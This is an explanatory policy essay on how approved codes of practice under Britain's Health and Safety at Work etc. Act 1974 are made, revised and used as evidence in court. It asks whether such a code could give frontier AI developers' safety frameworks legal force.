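# Giving frontier AI safety practices the legal weight of an approved code of practice

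## What is an approved code of practice, and why consider one for frontier AI?

An approved code of practice gives practical advice on how to meet a legal safety duty. The British workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), approves such codes with a minister's consent under the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* (the 1974 Act). The Act requires employers to keep people safe but leaves the method largely to them. Firms do not have to follow a code, but a firm that is prosecuted and has not followed it must show that it met the duty some other way.

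The companies that build the most capable AI models also have safety documents, which most of them wrote voluntarily and can rewrite when they like. Whether British law could give the practices in them the kind of weight it gives an approved code depends a good deal on what the codes were originally for.

### The design of the 1974 Act

In May 1970 Barbara Castle, Britain's employment secretary, appointed a committee under Lord Robens, chairman of the National Coal Board, to review workplace safety law. Around 1,000 people a year were then being killed at work and half a million injured, according to *Reflections on Robens* (Ashton, 2022). Britain had nine groups of safety statutes and nearly 500 subordinate instruments, yet in roughly five out of six reported factory accidents, nobody had broken a specific rule. New regulations also took five years on average to get from first draft to law,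 and one took fifteen.

In *Safety and Health at Work*, Lord Robens and his committee (1972) argued that an employer's basic responsibility belongs in the statute because it hardly changes. The technical means of meeting it change all the time, so a regulation that prescribes them soon goes out of date. The committee therefore wanted regulations to state objectives wherever practicable, with the methods in separate documents that are easier to revise. It also recommended considering whether a code would be enough before making any new regulation. There was a precedent in air pollution law, which required factories to use "the best practicable means" of preventing offensive smoke and gases. The chief inspector discussed the technical possibilities with everyone concerned and then published standards, and a factory that met them was presumed to have met the legal requirement.

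The committee acknowledged that codes do not always work better than regulations. Reported accidents at power presses fell from 503 in 1964 to 159 in 1971 after ministers brought in specific regulations, and the committee accepted this fall as strong evidence for regulation in some circumstances. The Trades Union Congress at first opposed replacing specific requirements with a general duty of care, though Ashton records that it later joined the employers' confederation in pressing for the reforms.

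Parliament adopted most of the design. Section 2 of the 1974 Act requires employers to protect their employees' health, safety and welfare at work, so far as is reasonably practicable. Section 3 extends a similar duty to people outside the firm whom its business may affect. This duty is more relevant to AI, because most of the people a dangerous model might hurt do not work for the developer. Three further layers sit beneath these duties.

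| Layer | Who makes it | Its force |
|---|---|---|
| General duties | Parliament, in the 1974 Act | Binding; breach is a criminal offence |
| Regulations | The Secretary of State | Binding; most set a goal, some prescribe a method |
| Approved codes of practice | HSE, with the Secretary of State's consent | Optional, with consequences in court for a firm that departs from them |
| Ordinary guidance | HSE | Optional; inspectors may refer to it |

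A firm that follows an approved code will be doing enough to comply with the law on the matters the code covers, whereas HSE (2024) says that following ordinary guidance is "normally" enough. If the prosecution proves that a firm departed from an approved code, the firm must show under section 17 of the 1974 Act that it complied with the law in some other way. A firm that departs from guidance does not take on this burden.

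This goes further than Robens proposed. His committee wanted tribunals to take codes into account in disputes over inspectors' notices, but Parliament gave the codes a role in criminal trials. The shift from regulations to codes that Robens had hoped for happened slowly and only in part. Applebey (1979), in *British Legislation on Health and Safety at Work*, counted only two codes in the first five years, with more than 50 new regulations on the way. By 2011 there were 53 codes and about 200 regulations, according to *Reclaiming Health and Safety for All*, Löfstedt's review of the system.

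### What "so far as is reasonably practicable" demands

The qualifier in the general duties takes its meaning from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a coal-mining case older than the 1974 Act. According to the Barbados Labour Department's *Reasonably Practicable*, a Mr Edwards was killed when an underground roadway collapsed as he walked along it, and the National Coal Board maintained that shoring it up would have been prohibitively expensive. When his widow sued, the Court of Appeal held that a mine owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The owner escapes liability only by proving "a gross disproportion between them", with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice. According to a 2017 case note by the charity CASCAIDr, the burden fell on the owner because the Coal Mines Act 1911 imposed an absolute duty to secure the roof, and impracticability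 was the only defence. The trade magazine SHP, in *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk*, points out that this was a personal-injury claim and not a prosecution. HSE has nonetheless made the case the foundation of its approach.

Suppose a machine has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of killing its operator, and a guard lasting ten years would remove the risk entirely. Over its life the guard prevents, on average, one hundredth of a death. If preventing a death is worth £2 million (a round figure for illustration), the guard's benefit is £20,000. An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject any guard that cost more. The *Edwards* test is stricter. HSE's guidance on cost-benefit analysis gives a rule of thumb that a firm should accept costs of up to three times the benefits where workers bear the risk. The rule dates back to HSE's evidence to the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear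 power station. Under it, the firm must buy the guard if it costs £45,000 but may refuse if it costs £400,000. For risks to the public, the factor is 2 where the risk is low and 10 where it is high. Nuclear inspectors use these numbers only as a starting point. HSE has no formula for "gross", and the courts have given no authoritative guidance on which factors to weigh.

In practice, inspectors seldom need to do the calculation. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* ("as low as reasonably practicable", which HSE treats as the same test) tells them to compare a firm's precautions with recognised good practice, and to go back to first principles where a case is complex or a technology is too new to have any good practice. It also warns that a precaution does not become the legal standard just because a few firms have adopted it; HSE has to evaluate and recognise it first. Frontier AI is in roughly that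 position now, because a number of firms have adopted precautions but no British regulator has the job of deciding which of them count as good practice.

### Frontier AI and safety frameworks

The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will test such models for severe risks and what it will do when it finds them. The developer usually sets a capability threshold in advance, which is a level of ability at which it will add stronger safeguards or stop.

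Developers began publishing these documents in September 2023, when Anthropic issued the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The next month, the UK government was about to host the first AI Safety Summit and encouraged other leading companies to publish their safety policies. It also published its own overview of the practices then in use or under discussion. The government said it was not mandating any of these practices, but the overview suggested that a company might accept a risk only after reducing it to a level "as low as reasonably practicable", which is HSE's phrase.

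At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to assess risks across a model's life, set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain how they would keep risks within those thresholds, and decide what they would do if a model exceeded them. Four more companies joined later. METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, counted twelve companies with a published framework in March 2025 (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). Of the other eight signatories, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six with no framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. More companies have probably published frameworks since.

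The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that the frameworks are similar in outline but differ on particulars such as where the thresholds lie and how often to test. They also change quickly. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy in about three years, which is less time than it once took to draft an average factory regulation.

### The proposal and the case for it

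Parliament would place a general duty on frontier AI developers, modelled on section 3, to ensure so far as is reasonably practicable that their models do not expose people to severe harm. A regulator would then write and approve one common code on how to meet that duty, drawing on the better practices in companies' safety frameworks. A company's own framework would not gain legal force merely because the company had published it.

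For example, the code might call for developers to test, before release, whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, and to repeat the test after any major upgrade. Skipping the repeat would not in itself be an offence. But if the developer were prosecuted for breaching the general duty, it would have to satisfy the court that it had met the duty in another way, perhaps by restricting who could use the upgraded model.

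A legal duty has to exist before a code can be attached to it. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, HSE's account of its own decision-making, rules out using codes to bring in higher duties "by the back door" and treats a code as insufficient where the statute offers no strong "peg" to hang it on. A code for frontier AI with no duty above it would be ordinary guidance.

Developers would mainly gain certainty. A duty only to do whatever is reasonably practicable leaves a company guessing what that requires, especially with a new technology, where there is little recognised good practice to copy. According to HSE, one merit of an approved code is that it can in effect define reasonable practicability, which restrains over-anxious firms, over-enthusiastic inspectors and consultants who oversell.

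The scheme would also be flexible. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) contrast regulation by high-level principles ("frontier AI systems should be safe and secure") with specific rules, such as an obligation to test models under a named protocol. An approved code falls somewhere between the two, because it can name a protocol and still allow a developer to use a better one. HSE considers codes particularly effective where technology is developing rapidly and opening up new ways of achieving good practice, which is plainly true of AI. It also favours them where an industry is highly organised, homogeneous and capable of a fair degree of self-regulation. AI fits that description much less well, since eight of the twenty companies that signed up at Seoul or afterwards had not produced the kind of framework they had promised.

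An approved code would also narrow the question for courts. Without one, a judge or jury would have to work out from first principles whether a developer had tested its model adequately, while expert witnesses disagreed. If a code existed and the developer had not followed it, the developer would have to show that its alternative was good enough. This may be the most important consideration, because a developer is likely to know far more about its own model than any prosecutor does.

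One worry about the scheme is regulatory capture, meaning that developers might come to control the code and make it serve them instead of the public. Another is that the code might lock in standards before anyone knows which precautions work.

### Who has proposed it

Nobody appears to have published a scheme that combines a general duty on frontier developers, an approved code drawn from their safety frameworks, and the section 17 burden on developers who depart from the code. Several authors have proposed parts of it.

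Carnegie UK (2023) makes the closest proposal on the duty. The charity, whose earlier work shaped the Online Safety Bill, told the government that a statutory duty of care enforced by a regulator, as in the 1974 Act, could serve as a base-level principle across the use of AI. Much like Robens, it reasoned that a duty concerning the outcomes of a company's systems and processes does not go out of date when the technology changes. Carnegie UK also pointed to a neglected parliamentary answer from 2018, in which the government confirmed that section 6 of the 1974 Act applies to AI and machine learning software. Section 6 requires designers and suppliers to ensure that articles for use at work are safe, and the government said that suppliers themselves must devise sufficient tests. So part of the AI industry already has a general duty, but no AI-specific code accompanies it. HSE's statement of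 its regulatory approach to AI deals mainly with workplaces and products for use in them, so a model that helped a stranger make a weapon at home would probably fall outside the duty. Carnegie UK was writing in June 2023, three months before the first safety frameworks appeared, so it could not have suggested building a code from them.

The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) supports binding risk-management and reporting obligations for well-resourced developers, in line with their existing voluntary commitments. Contributors to this joint position paper included staff of Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, who did not necessarily endorse all of it. The paper advises against copying the commitments into primary legislation, because not all of them translate easily into legal requirements, and prefers to delegate technical detail to regulators and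 expert bodies. It also notes that companies often ignore voluntary codes when nobody monitors or enforces them. An approved code would be one way to delegate the technical detail, but the paper does not mention approved codes or say what should happen when a developer departs from the delegated standards.

Other proposals describe the mechanism in less detail or ask for something stronger. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) called for standard-setting processes to identify suitable requirements for developers. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, wants Britain to enforce the Seoul principles, with mandatory testing before deployment. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* proposes giving an independent body statutory authority to set and enforce standards, and lists fines and pre-deployment licensing among the possible tools. Licensing goes well beyond the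 1974 Act's codes because a developer would need permission before releasing a model.

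## How is an approved code of practice drafted, consulted on and updated?

HSE can approve a code without a vote in Parliament. Under section 16 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, it has to consult, obtain a minister's consent and issue a written notice. HSE decides almost everything else, including who writes the code.

### The steps in section 16

A code must give practical guidance on a particular legal requirement. The requirement may come from health and safety regulations, some older statutes or the general duties in sections 2 to 7 of the Act. HSE could therefore attach a code directly to section 3, the duty to people outside the firm, though most codes accompany a set of regulations.

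Before seeking the Secretary of State's consent, HSE must consult whichever government departments and other bodies it considers appropriate, and any that the Secretary of State has told it to consult. Section 16 does not mention employers, trade unions or the public. If the Secretary of State consents, HSE issues a notice that identifies the code, gives the date the approval takes effect and specifies the legal provisions the code covers. The code affects a trial only if the charge concerns one of those provisions.

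HSE follows the same steps to approve a revision. To withdraw its approval, it must consult the same bodies, obtain consent again and issue a notice giving the end date. Section 16 sets no deadline for these steps and does not require HSE to review a code at set intervals, so an old code keeps its legal status until HSE replaces it or withdraws its approval.

### Outside codes

HSE can write a code itself, issue one that somebody else prepared (section 16(1)(a)), or approve one that another body has issued or proposes to issue (section 16(1)(b)). Section 16(8) lets it approve only part of an outside code. An AI regulator with the same powers could, for example, approve an industry code's chapter on testing for biological weapons risks but leave out a chapter that let companies relax their safeguards whenever a rival did.

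HSE could not rewrite the chapter, though. Section 16(4) allows HSE to revise codes that it prepared, but it can only approve or reject proposed revisions to anyone else's code. If HSE disliked the wording, it would have to refuse approval, approve less of the text or persuade the author to change it. That gives the author a good deal of influence over what the code requires.

However, the author cannot change the approved text on its own. Section 16(7) defines an approved code as the version that HSE has approved. If the author published a weaker version, the old one would keep its legal status until HSE had consulted on the new one and obtained consent for it. Regulations can be different, because section 15 allows them to refer to an outside document "as revised or re-issued from time to time". The rule for codes looks much safer for AI safety frameworks, which companies rewrite at will.

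It is unclear whether HSE has ever used section 16(1)(b) to approve an industry's own code. HSE's list of its codes gives titles, reference numbers and dates but no authors. The nearest clear example comes from Northern Ireland, which has a separate regulator, HSENI. HSENI's *List of GB ACOPs approved for use in Northern Ireland* sets out British codes that it has adopted (ACOP is the usual abbreviation for an approved code of practice). After HSE updated its codes on confined spaces and lifting equipment, HSENI held its own statutory consultations on approving the new versions and on withdrawing approval from the old lifting code and Northern Ireland's own confined-spaces code. So a regulator can adopt a text it did not write, but it has to repeat the process when the text changes. However, those codes came from another public regulator, and HSE might well be more suspicious of a code written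 by the firms it polices.

### When HSE chooses a code

*Proposals to review HSE's Approved Codes of Practice* (2012), an APSE briefing for local authorities, reports two conditions HSE gave for using a code when it consulted on 30 of its codes that year. There must be preferred methods or standards for complying with the law, and the issue must be one on which HSE should, in most cases, strongly encourage firms to use those methods. HSE uses ordinary guidance where firms need more freedom to find what suits them. It has mainly kept codes for high-risk activities that call for some precision.

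Codes also have to leave room for alternatives, so if only one method is acceptable, HSE needs a regulation.

Some codes fail because they add too little to the regulations they support, or because they go beyond them. According to the trade journal Health and Safety Bulletin, HSE decided to withdraw its code on preventing accidents to children in agriculture partly because the regulations were so specific that the code added little. HSE argued that its code on gas service pipes went beyond what the Pipelines Safety Regulations 1996 required. Its own policy warns against adding requirements through the "back door" in this way.

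Frontier AI would meet the second of the 2012 conditions more easily than the first. There is a strong case for pressing developers to test for catastrophic misuse, but a regulator would have to decide which testing method it preferred before approving a code.

### The part played by employers, unions and the public

HSE usually does much more than section 16 requires. Its officials prepare a draft, its board approves the draft for public consultation, and officials then bring the responses and a final text back to the board before the minister gives consent. Several consultations in 2013 lasted about twelve weeks, though the one on docks lasted six. HSE can also consult on a code and changes to regulations together. HSE's *The Control of Lead at Work Regulations 2002 exposure values* covered both the legal exposure levels and the code that accompanies them.

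Employers and unions sometimes help to settle the wording. In July 2013 HSE met separately with Port Skills and Safety, the ports industry's safety body, and the Unite union to go through the first three sections of a new docks code. HSE's chief executive reported "slow but steady progress", and the two sides agreed that a joint meeting with HSE would help. Only about six of the consultation draft's 36 pages had the status of an approved code, and the rest were guidance. Most of the published documents also mix the two.

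An industry's own standard can also replace a code. While preparing to withdraw the gas pipes code, HSE worked with the industry's professional engineering institute to move material from the code into the institute's technical standard. Companies kept the practical advice, but a standard that HSE has not approved does not shift the burden of proof in a prosecution.

HSE met more resistance when it tried something similar in construction. In 2014 it proposed to replace the construction code with guidance written by the industry. The consultation drew 1,427 responses, and Construction Management reported that around 500 came from individual "CDM coordinators", whose statutory role HSE proposed to abolish in the same package. Partly because respondents supported the code, HSE's officials then suggested keeping a short version. Yet the document HSE published in 2015 is titled *Guidance on Regulations*,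 and HSE's list shows no new construction code alongside it.

A count of responses is therefore a poor guide to what people think of a code, because those with the most at stake reply in large numbers. HSE may also disagree with them.

### The Löfstedt review

The largest test of this process followed Professor Ragnar Löfstedt's review of health and safety law, which the government published in November 2011. Löfstedt found broad support for approved codes as a vital part of the system, but also a risk that readers would confuse regulations, codes and guidance. He told a breakfast briefing in January 2012, "Frankly, I don't understand it... and I'm a professor". The law firm Clyde & Co thought, in *Approved Codes Of Practice*, that readers of many of the codes might sympathise.

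Löfstedt recommended that HSE review all its codes, of which he counted 53 and HSE counted 52. CMS's *HSE Consultation On Proposals To Review HSE Approved Codes Of Practice* (2012) reports that in its initial review HSE considered whether a code was the right format, whether its methods were enough to secure compliance, whether its advice was legally and technically current, and how many businesses it applied to.

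HSE then consulted on 30 of the codes until 14 September 2012. It proposed to revise, merge or withdraw 15 by the end of 2013, and to make minor or no changes to the other 15. Another 20 had to wait for reviews of the legislation in their sectors, and HSE was dealing with the last two separately.

HSE also proposed limiting every code to 32 pages, except in exceptional circumstances. Clyde & Co reported that 70% of respondents opposed a limit and that businesses wanted codes to be "as long as they need to be". The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers (APIL), which represents claimants' lawyers, made a similar objection in its *Consultation on proposals to review HSE's Approved Codes of Practice (ACOPs)* (2012). It pointed out that long documents can have contents pages, and that printing costs matter little when people read the text online. The board dropped the idea in December 2012. The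 limit would have been odd for technical subjects. HSE's draft code on dangerous substances and explosive atmospheres, which merged five existing codes, ran to 139 pages.

APIL made the more basic complaint that nobody could judge the proposals without seeing the new wording. The 2012 paper described most changes only in outline. The board agreed to consult again on the codes it wanted to change substantially, and HSE published drafts of several during 2013.

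Respondents had less success in defending the code on the management of health and safety at work, known as L21. It was perhaps HSE's most general code, covering matters such as risk assessment and competent advice. Löfstedt had said it would particularly benefit from a comprehensive review, and Health and Safety Bulletin thought he expected HSE to improve it, but HSE proposed to scrap it. Of the 214 respondents who expressed a view, 52% opposed this, including most of the significant representative bodies in health and safety. HSE's officials replied that the objections did not address their main point, that a code was the wrong way to give guidance on the regulations it covered.

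The board waited to see the replacement guidance before agreeing to the withdrawal in January 2013, and HSE withdrew the code at the end of July. The Institution of Occupational Safety and Health, a professional body, started a petition to keep it. By October the petition had 9,407 signatures, well short of the 100,000 needed to be considered for a debate in Parliament. The regulations stayed in force throughout, but employers lost an authoritative account of how to comply with them, and prosecutors lost the advantage that the code had given them against a firm that ignored it.

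HSE proposed a different remedy for the code on legionella, the bacterium that causes Legionnaires' disease. It would keep a code but move the technical detail into separate online guidance, which it could update more often. About 71% of respondents agreed, a lower share than for most of the proposals, possibly because businesses would have to look in two places. An AI regulator might want a similar split, with a code that requires a certain kind of test and guidance that describes the current best version of it. But a company could ignore the guidance without taking on any burden of proof, so the regulator would have to put anything it considered essential into the code.

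By March 2014 HSE had revised five codes, merged nine into three and withdrawn five, according to a minister's answer in UKPOL's *Stephen Timms* (2014). That left 41 of the original 52. Fourteen more were due for review by the end of the year, and another 19 depended on changes to legislation. Counting the entries on HSE's list would overstate the number in force today, because the list still includes codes that HSE had withdrawn or merged by March 2014, such as the one on safety data sheets.

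### L24: one code through revision

*Workplace health, safety and welfare* (L24) is the code for the Workplace (Health, Safety and Welfare) Regulations 1992. It covers matters such as temperature, cleaning, doors and toilets. HSE wrote it in 1992. A new edition was due in November 2013, and HSE had published it by March 2014. It replaced a text that HSE's list dates to 2001.

In the 2012 consultation, 167 of the 185 respondents who addressed L24 supported updating it. HSE then published a full draft and consulted on it from 7 May to 30 July 2013. Support for the draft was weaker, with 88 of 134 respondents in favour. Most replies came from trade union representatives and safety professionals. HSE suggested that business groups might not have replied because they had no concerns, which is plausible, but their silence is weak evidence of what employers thought.

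HSE had told users at the start of the review that changes to its codes would not alter anyone's legal responsibilities. APIL's *Consultation on proposed new draft Approved Code of Practice* (2013) disputed this for L24. It set the old and new texts side by side and argued that several duties had shrunk in the redrafting:

| Subject | Old code | 2013 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | Take steps to ensure that repair and maintenance work is done properly | Maintain and check equipment whose failure could put workers at "serious risk" |
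| Cleaning | Clean floors and indoor traffic routes at least once a week | Clean workplaces "regularly" so that dirt does not build up |
| Risk assessment | Mentions the employer's duty to assess risks | No equivalent passage |

HSE was right on the law, since a code cannot amend a regulation and the regulation on maintenance is not limited to serious risks. But APIL was concerned with what employers would do, and many of them read the code without reading the regulations. HSE itself tells them that following a code is enough to comply with the law on the matters it covers. If the code requires maintenance only where the risk is serious, an employer has good reason to do no more, and an inspector will find it difficult to demand more. APIL's complaint about maintenance therefore seems sound, even allowing for its interest in rules that help injured claimants.

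APIL's complaint about cleaning is weaker. It cited *Bassie v Merseyside*, in which a man broke his kneecap after slipping on dust in a room that his employer cleaned once a week. APIL took the case to show why a code should give a cleaning schedule for each type of room. But the old code's minimum for floors was a weekly clean, and that had not been enough. The new instruction to stop dirt building up arguably described the employer's failure better than the weekly minimum did.

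Drafters of a code for frontier AI would face the same choice. If the code required developers to test a model "regularly", they could choose a convenient interval. A duty to test every six months would be easy to check, but it might be far too slow in a year of rapid progress.

None of the changes that Health and Safety Bulletin recorded after the consultation dealt with APIL's points. The draft had mistakenly classed a provision on protective clothing, rest facilities and exposure as guidance, and HSE restored it to the code in the final version. HSE also added guidance on equal toilet provision for men and women. It had left a maximum workplace temperature out of the consultation, saying there was too little evidence for one. Thirty-five respondents raised it anyway, and HSE offered them better information and advice.

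The board returned to the question of temperature in January 2025, when it considered new changes to L24 on assessing and managing the risks of extreme temperatures, according to minutes in HSE (2025). It noted that the evidence on workplace temperature had not changed. The government had changed, however, and Westminster Brief's *Maximum Temperature for Indoor Workplaces* (2026) reports that a minister told the House of Lords in July 2026 that the new government's manifesto had recognised concerns about high workplace temperatures. The British Safety Council reported that unions want a legal limit of 30°C for indoor work, or 27°C if it is strenuous.

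The board agreed to put its preferred option to the minister before any public consultation, and HSE planned to talk to worker representatives early. Section 16 requires the minister's consent only at the end, but in practice a minister can influence a code from the beginning and delay it by taking a long time to decide.

### How long a code takes to change

In 2013, HSE could turn a draft into a final text in about five months. Producing a draft to consult on often took much longer.

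| Code | Starting point | Later point | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous substances | Board approved a draft, May 2013 | Final text due before the board, October 2013 | 5 months |
| Workplace (L24), 2013 revision | Consultation on the principle began, July 2012 | Board approved the final text, September 2013 | 14 months |
| Hazardous substances | HSE's original target for consulting, September 2010 | Final text due before the board, October 2013 | About 3 years |
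| Quarries | Board agreed to consult, January 2010 | Board approved minor changes, August 2013 | 3 years 7 months |
| Workplace (L24), current revision | Board cleared proposals for the minister, January 2025 | Public consultation still to come, September 2026 | 19 months so far |

The quick results in 2013 probably make the process look faster than it usually is, since the government had set a deadline and HSE was working through many codes at once. The quarries code better illustrates a routine update. Although the changes were minor, HSE put them on hold for a government campaign against red tape and then for the Löfstedt review. The hazardous substances code was held up first by possible changes to the rules on biological agents and genetically modified organisms, and then by the same review.

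The current revision of L24 has been slow, although ministers say the subject matters to them. In a written answer of 4 September 2026, in UK Parliament's *Employment* (2026), the responsible minister, Sir Stephen Timms, said only that HSE "will be launching" a consultation.

This is still quicker than drafting a factory regulation was before the 1974 Act, but it would be too slow to keep up with Anthropic, which has published a new version of its safety policy about every four months on average. Even in 2013, when HSE already had a draft and a government deadline to meet, it needed five months.

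## How does a court use an approved code as evidence?

An approved code matters most in court when a firm has departed from it, because section 17 of the 1974 Act then shifts part of the burden of proof to the firm. This helps the prosecution less on charges where section 40 already places much of the burden on the defendant, as it does in many cases.

### The rule in section 17

Under section 17 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, failing to observe a code does not "of itself" make anyone liable in civil or criminal proceedings. The rest of the section applies only to criminal proceedings, and only if HSE had an approved code in force for the relevant legal provision at the time of the alleged breach.

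Any part of an approved code that appears relevant to the court is admissible in evidence. By contrast, ordinary guidance is inadmissible unless an expert introduces it, according to HSE's *Public documents*, part of its guide for prosecutors.

The more important rule applies once the prosecution proves that the firm failed to observe a relevant provision of the code. If that provision bears on something the prosecution has to prove, the court takes that matter as proved "unless the court is satisfied" that the firm complied with the law in some other way. The prosecution still has to prove the rest of its case.

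HSE's *Proving the offence* describes this as a reverse burden. The firm has to show on the balance of probabilities, meaning more likely than not, that it complied, whereas the prosecution has to make the jury or magistrates sure of guilt. HSE cites no case that settles the standard of proof for section 17, but the section's wording supports HSE's reading.

### A worked example: the machine guard

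Suppose HSE has approved a code for section 2, the duty to employees, and the code recommends inspecting the guard on a cutting machine every week. A joinery firm inspects its guard once a month. No one has been injured, but an inspector notices this in the firm's log, and HSE prosecutes the firm for failing to ensure its employees' safety so far as is reasonably practicable.

The prosecution must prove that the firm employed the machine's operators and that they faced a risk to their safety. It does not have to prove an injury, because HSE's *Drafting informations* explains that the offence lies in exposing people to risk. But the risk could be difficult to prove if the guard was sound when the inspector visited. The prosecution might argue that if a guard worked loose just after an inspection, the blade could be exposed for about four weeks. The firm's expert might reply that guards of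 this kind never work loose so quickly.

The code makes the prosecution's case easier to prove. The prosecution can prove that HSE had approved the code for section 2, that weekly inspection is relevant to the risk, and that the log shows 12 inspections in a year instead of 52. On a natural reading of section 17, the court then treats the risk as proved unless the firm satisfies the court otherwise.

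The firm might reply under section 17 that it protected the operators by another method, such as a sensor that stopped the blade whenever the guard moved and that staff tested at the start of every shift. Or it might accept that there was a risk but argue under section 40 that doing more was not reasonably practicable, for example because each inspection meant dismantling the machine at a cost grossly disproportionate to the danger. The firm has to prove either answer on the balance of probabilities.

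The standard of proof could decide a close case. Suppose the jury thinks there is a 40% chance that the sensor made monthly inspections safe enough. If the prosecution had to disprove this, the jury would have a reasonable doubt and would acquit. But the burden is on the firm, so the jury should convict unless the firm succeeds under section 40. If the jury put the chance at 55%, it should acquit despite serious doubts about the sensor.

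If HSE had put the weekly inspection in ordinary guidance instead, the case would change as follows.

| Point in the case | Approved code | Ordinary guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Putting the text before the court | Admissible if relevant | An expert must introduce it |
| Proof that the firm inspected monthly | The court takes the risk as proved unless the firm shows that it complied another way | The prosecution can use it as evidence of the risk, but still has to prove the risk |
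| Whether doing more was reasonably practicable | The firm must prove that it was not | The firm must prove that it was not |

The last row is the same in both columns because section 40 applies with or without a code. Where a duty applies only so far as is reasonably practicable, the firm already has to justify not doing more, so an approved code gives the prosecution a smaller advantage over guidance than HSE's usual summary suggests.

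Guidance can still be influential. According to *Construction Insurance and UK Construction Contracts*, the guidance that replaced HSE's construction code in 2015 was likely to form an important part of any prosecution or defence.

A code makes more difference where the duty is not limited to what is reasonably practicable. Employers, for instance, must make a "suitable and sufficient" assessment of risks. Section 40 does not apply to that duty, so the prosecution has to prove that the assessment was inadequate. L21, the management code, could shift that burden to the employer until HSE withdrew it in 2013. If Parliament gave AI developers an unqualified duty to assess their models' risks, a code on how to do so might therefore carry more weight in court than a code attached only to a general duty modelled on section 3.

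### What *Chargot* requires the prosecution to prove

The leading case on what the prosecution must prove followed the death of Shaun Riley in January 2003, when the dumper truck he was driving on a construction site tipped over and buried him under its load of soil. CMS's *R v Chargot* records that no one saw the accident and that investigators never established its precise cause. Horlock and Snarr explain in *Proving it in reverse* that the House of Lords had to decide whether the prosecution needed to prove only a risk of injury or had to identify particular acts or omissions behind it.

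In December 2008 the Lords dismissed the defendants' appeal. They held that the prosecution must prove that the result described in section 2 or 3, such as employees' safety, "was not achieved or prevented" (quoted in Solicitors Journal's *Sweet tangerine*, 2011). The defendant must then prove its case under section 40. According to a summary in the London Criminal Courts Solicitors' Association's *Practice and Procedure* (2008), the prosecution does not have to prove specific breaches but must give the defendant fair notice of the case.

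Lord Hope said that when someone is injured at work, the facts are enough, at least initially, to show a breach of duty. Where the alleged risk has not led to an injury, he said, the prosecution has to identify the risk and prove how the defendant breached its duty.

If the blade had cut an operator's hand, the prosecution would hardly need section 17 to show there had been a risk. The code would mainly help it rebut a defence claim that nothing more was reasonably practicable. Although the burden of proof on this point is on the defence, HSE advises prosecutors to call evidence of what was reasonably practicable during their own case, because they may not be able to do so later.

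For frontier AI, section 17 would probably matter most before a disaster. A developer that skipped a test for biological weapons risks might have exposed the public to serious danger or to none, and without the test result a prosecutor would struggle to prove which. If an approved code called for the test, the burden of proof would shift to the developer. If someone had already used the model to make a weapon, the prosecution would have much better evidence of the danger, but would still need to link that danger to how the developer ran its business.

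### The presumption of innocence

Section 40 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* provides that "it shall be for the accused to prove" that doing more was not practicable or not reasonably practicable. In February 1975, an MP asked the government to reverse this burden of proof. According to Hansard (1975), the minister, Harold Walker, refused, reasoning that defendants would already have considered what was practicable as part of their statutory duty.

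The wording of section 40 did not settle whether the defendant bore an evidential or a legal burden, according to Henderson Chambers' *The reverse burden of proof in health and safety prosecutions* (2021). A defendant with a legal burden has to prove the point, while one with an evidential burden only has to produce enough evidence to raise the issue, which the prosecution must then disprove beyond reasonable doubt. Crown Courts reached conflicting decisions on the section, according to CMS's *Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 and the reverse burden*, until the Court of Appeal decided *Davies v Health and Safety Executive* in 2002.

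Mr Davies ran a plant hire firm, and a reversing JCB crushed one of his self-employed subcontractors to death. The trial judge told the jury that Mr Davies had to prove he could not reasonably have done more, and the jury convicted him. The Court of Appeal accepted that section 40 weakened the presumption of innocence to some extent, since a jury could convict a defendant while unsure whether he could have done more. It upheld the burden as justified, necessary and proportionate after considering what the prosecution had to prove first, whether the defendant could readily prove his side, and what threat to society the law addressed.

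The court reasoned that people who choose to run a regulated business accept the controls that come with it. The prosecution still had to prove that the defendant owed the duty and that the safety standard had not been met. The defendant would know what he had done and why, and in a complicated case he might be the only one with the relevant expertise. If he only had to raise the issue, the trial would focus on what the regulator thought he should have done, when Parliament had meant it to focus on what he did or ought to have done. The court also relied on the fact that Mr Davies did not face prison.

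That last reason no longer holds, because Parliament introduced a maximum sentence of two years in 2008. Lord Hope still approved *Davies* in *Chargot*, finding that the heavier penalties did not make the burden disproportionate.

Much of this reasoning would apply to a frontier developer, which holds the test results and employs many of the people able to interpret them. But the court assumed that a defendant should not find its case difficult to prove, and that assumption is weaker for a developer. An employer can usually call an engineer to explain why a sensor was as good as a weekly inspection. A developer could prove which tests it ran, but experts may not agree on whether any test would have revealed the danger. The burden of proof would then decide the verdict more often than it does in factory cases, and developers would have a stronger complaint about fairness than Mr Davies had.

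### A prosecution in practice

Reported prosecutions whose outcome clearly depended on section 17 are hard to find. A recent case under section 3 helps explain why. In 2015 a nursing home resident died of burns after scalding water entered the bath while two carers were washing her. The prosecution said that the bath had the wrong type of temperature-control valve, that the valve was defective and nobody had serviced it, and that staff lacked adequate training. It charged the company with exposing residents to a risk of scalding.

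Before the trial, the company and one of its directors asked the Court of Appeal in *R v AH Ltd* (2021) to reconsider *Davies*. Their barrister argued that reasonable practicability was an element of the offence, not a defence, so the prosecution should have to prove it. He added that HSE had ample powers to investigate, that both sides called experts in virtually every such case, and that prosecutors in dangerous driving cases managed without a reverse burden. The court refused permission to appeal, mainly because *Chargot* was binding. It did not address the arguments about modern investigations in detail, and the Supreme Court could still consider them.

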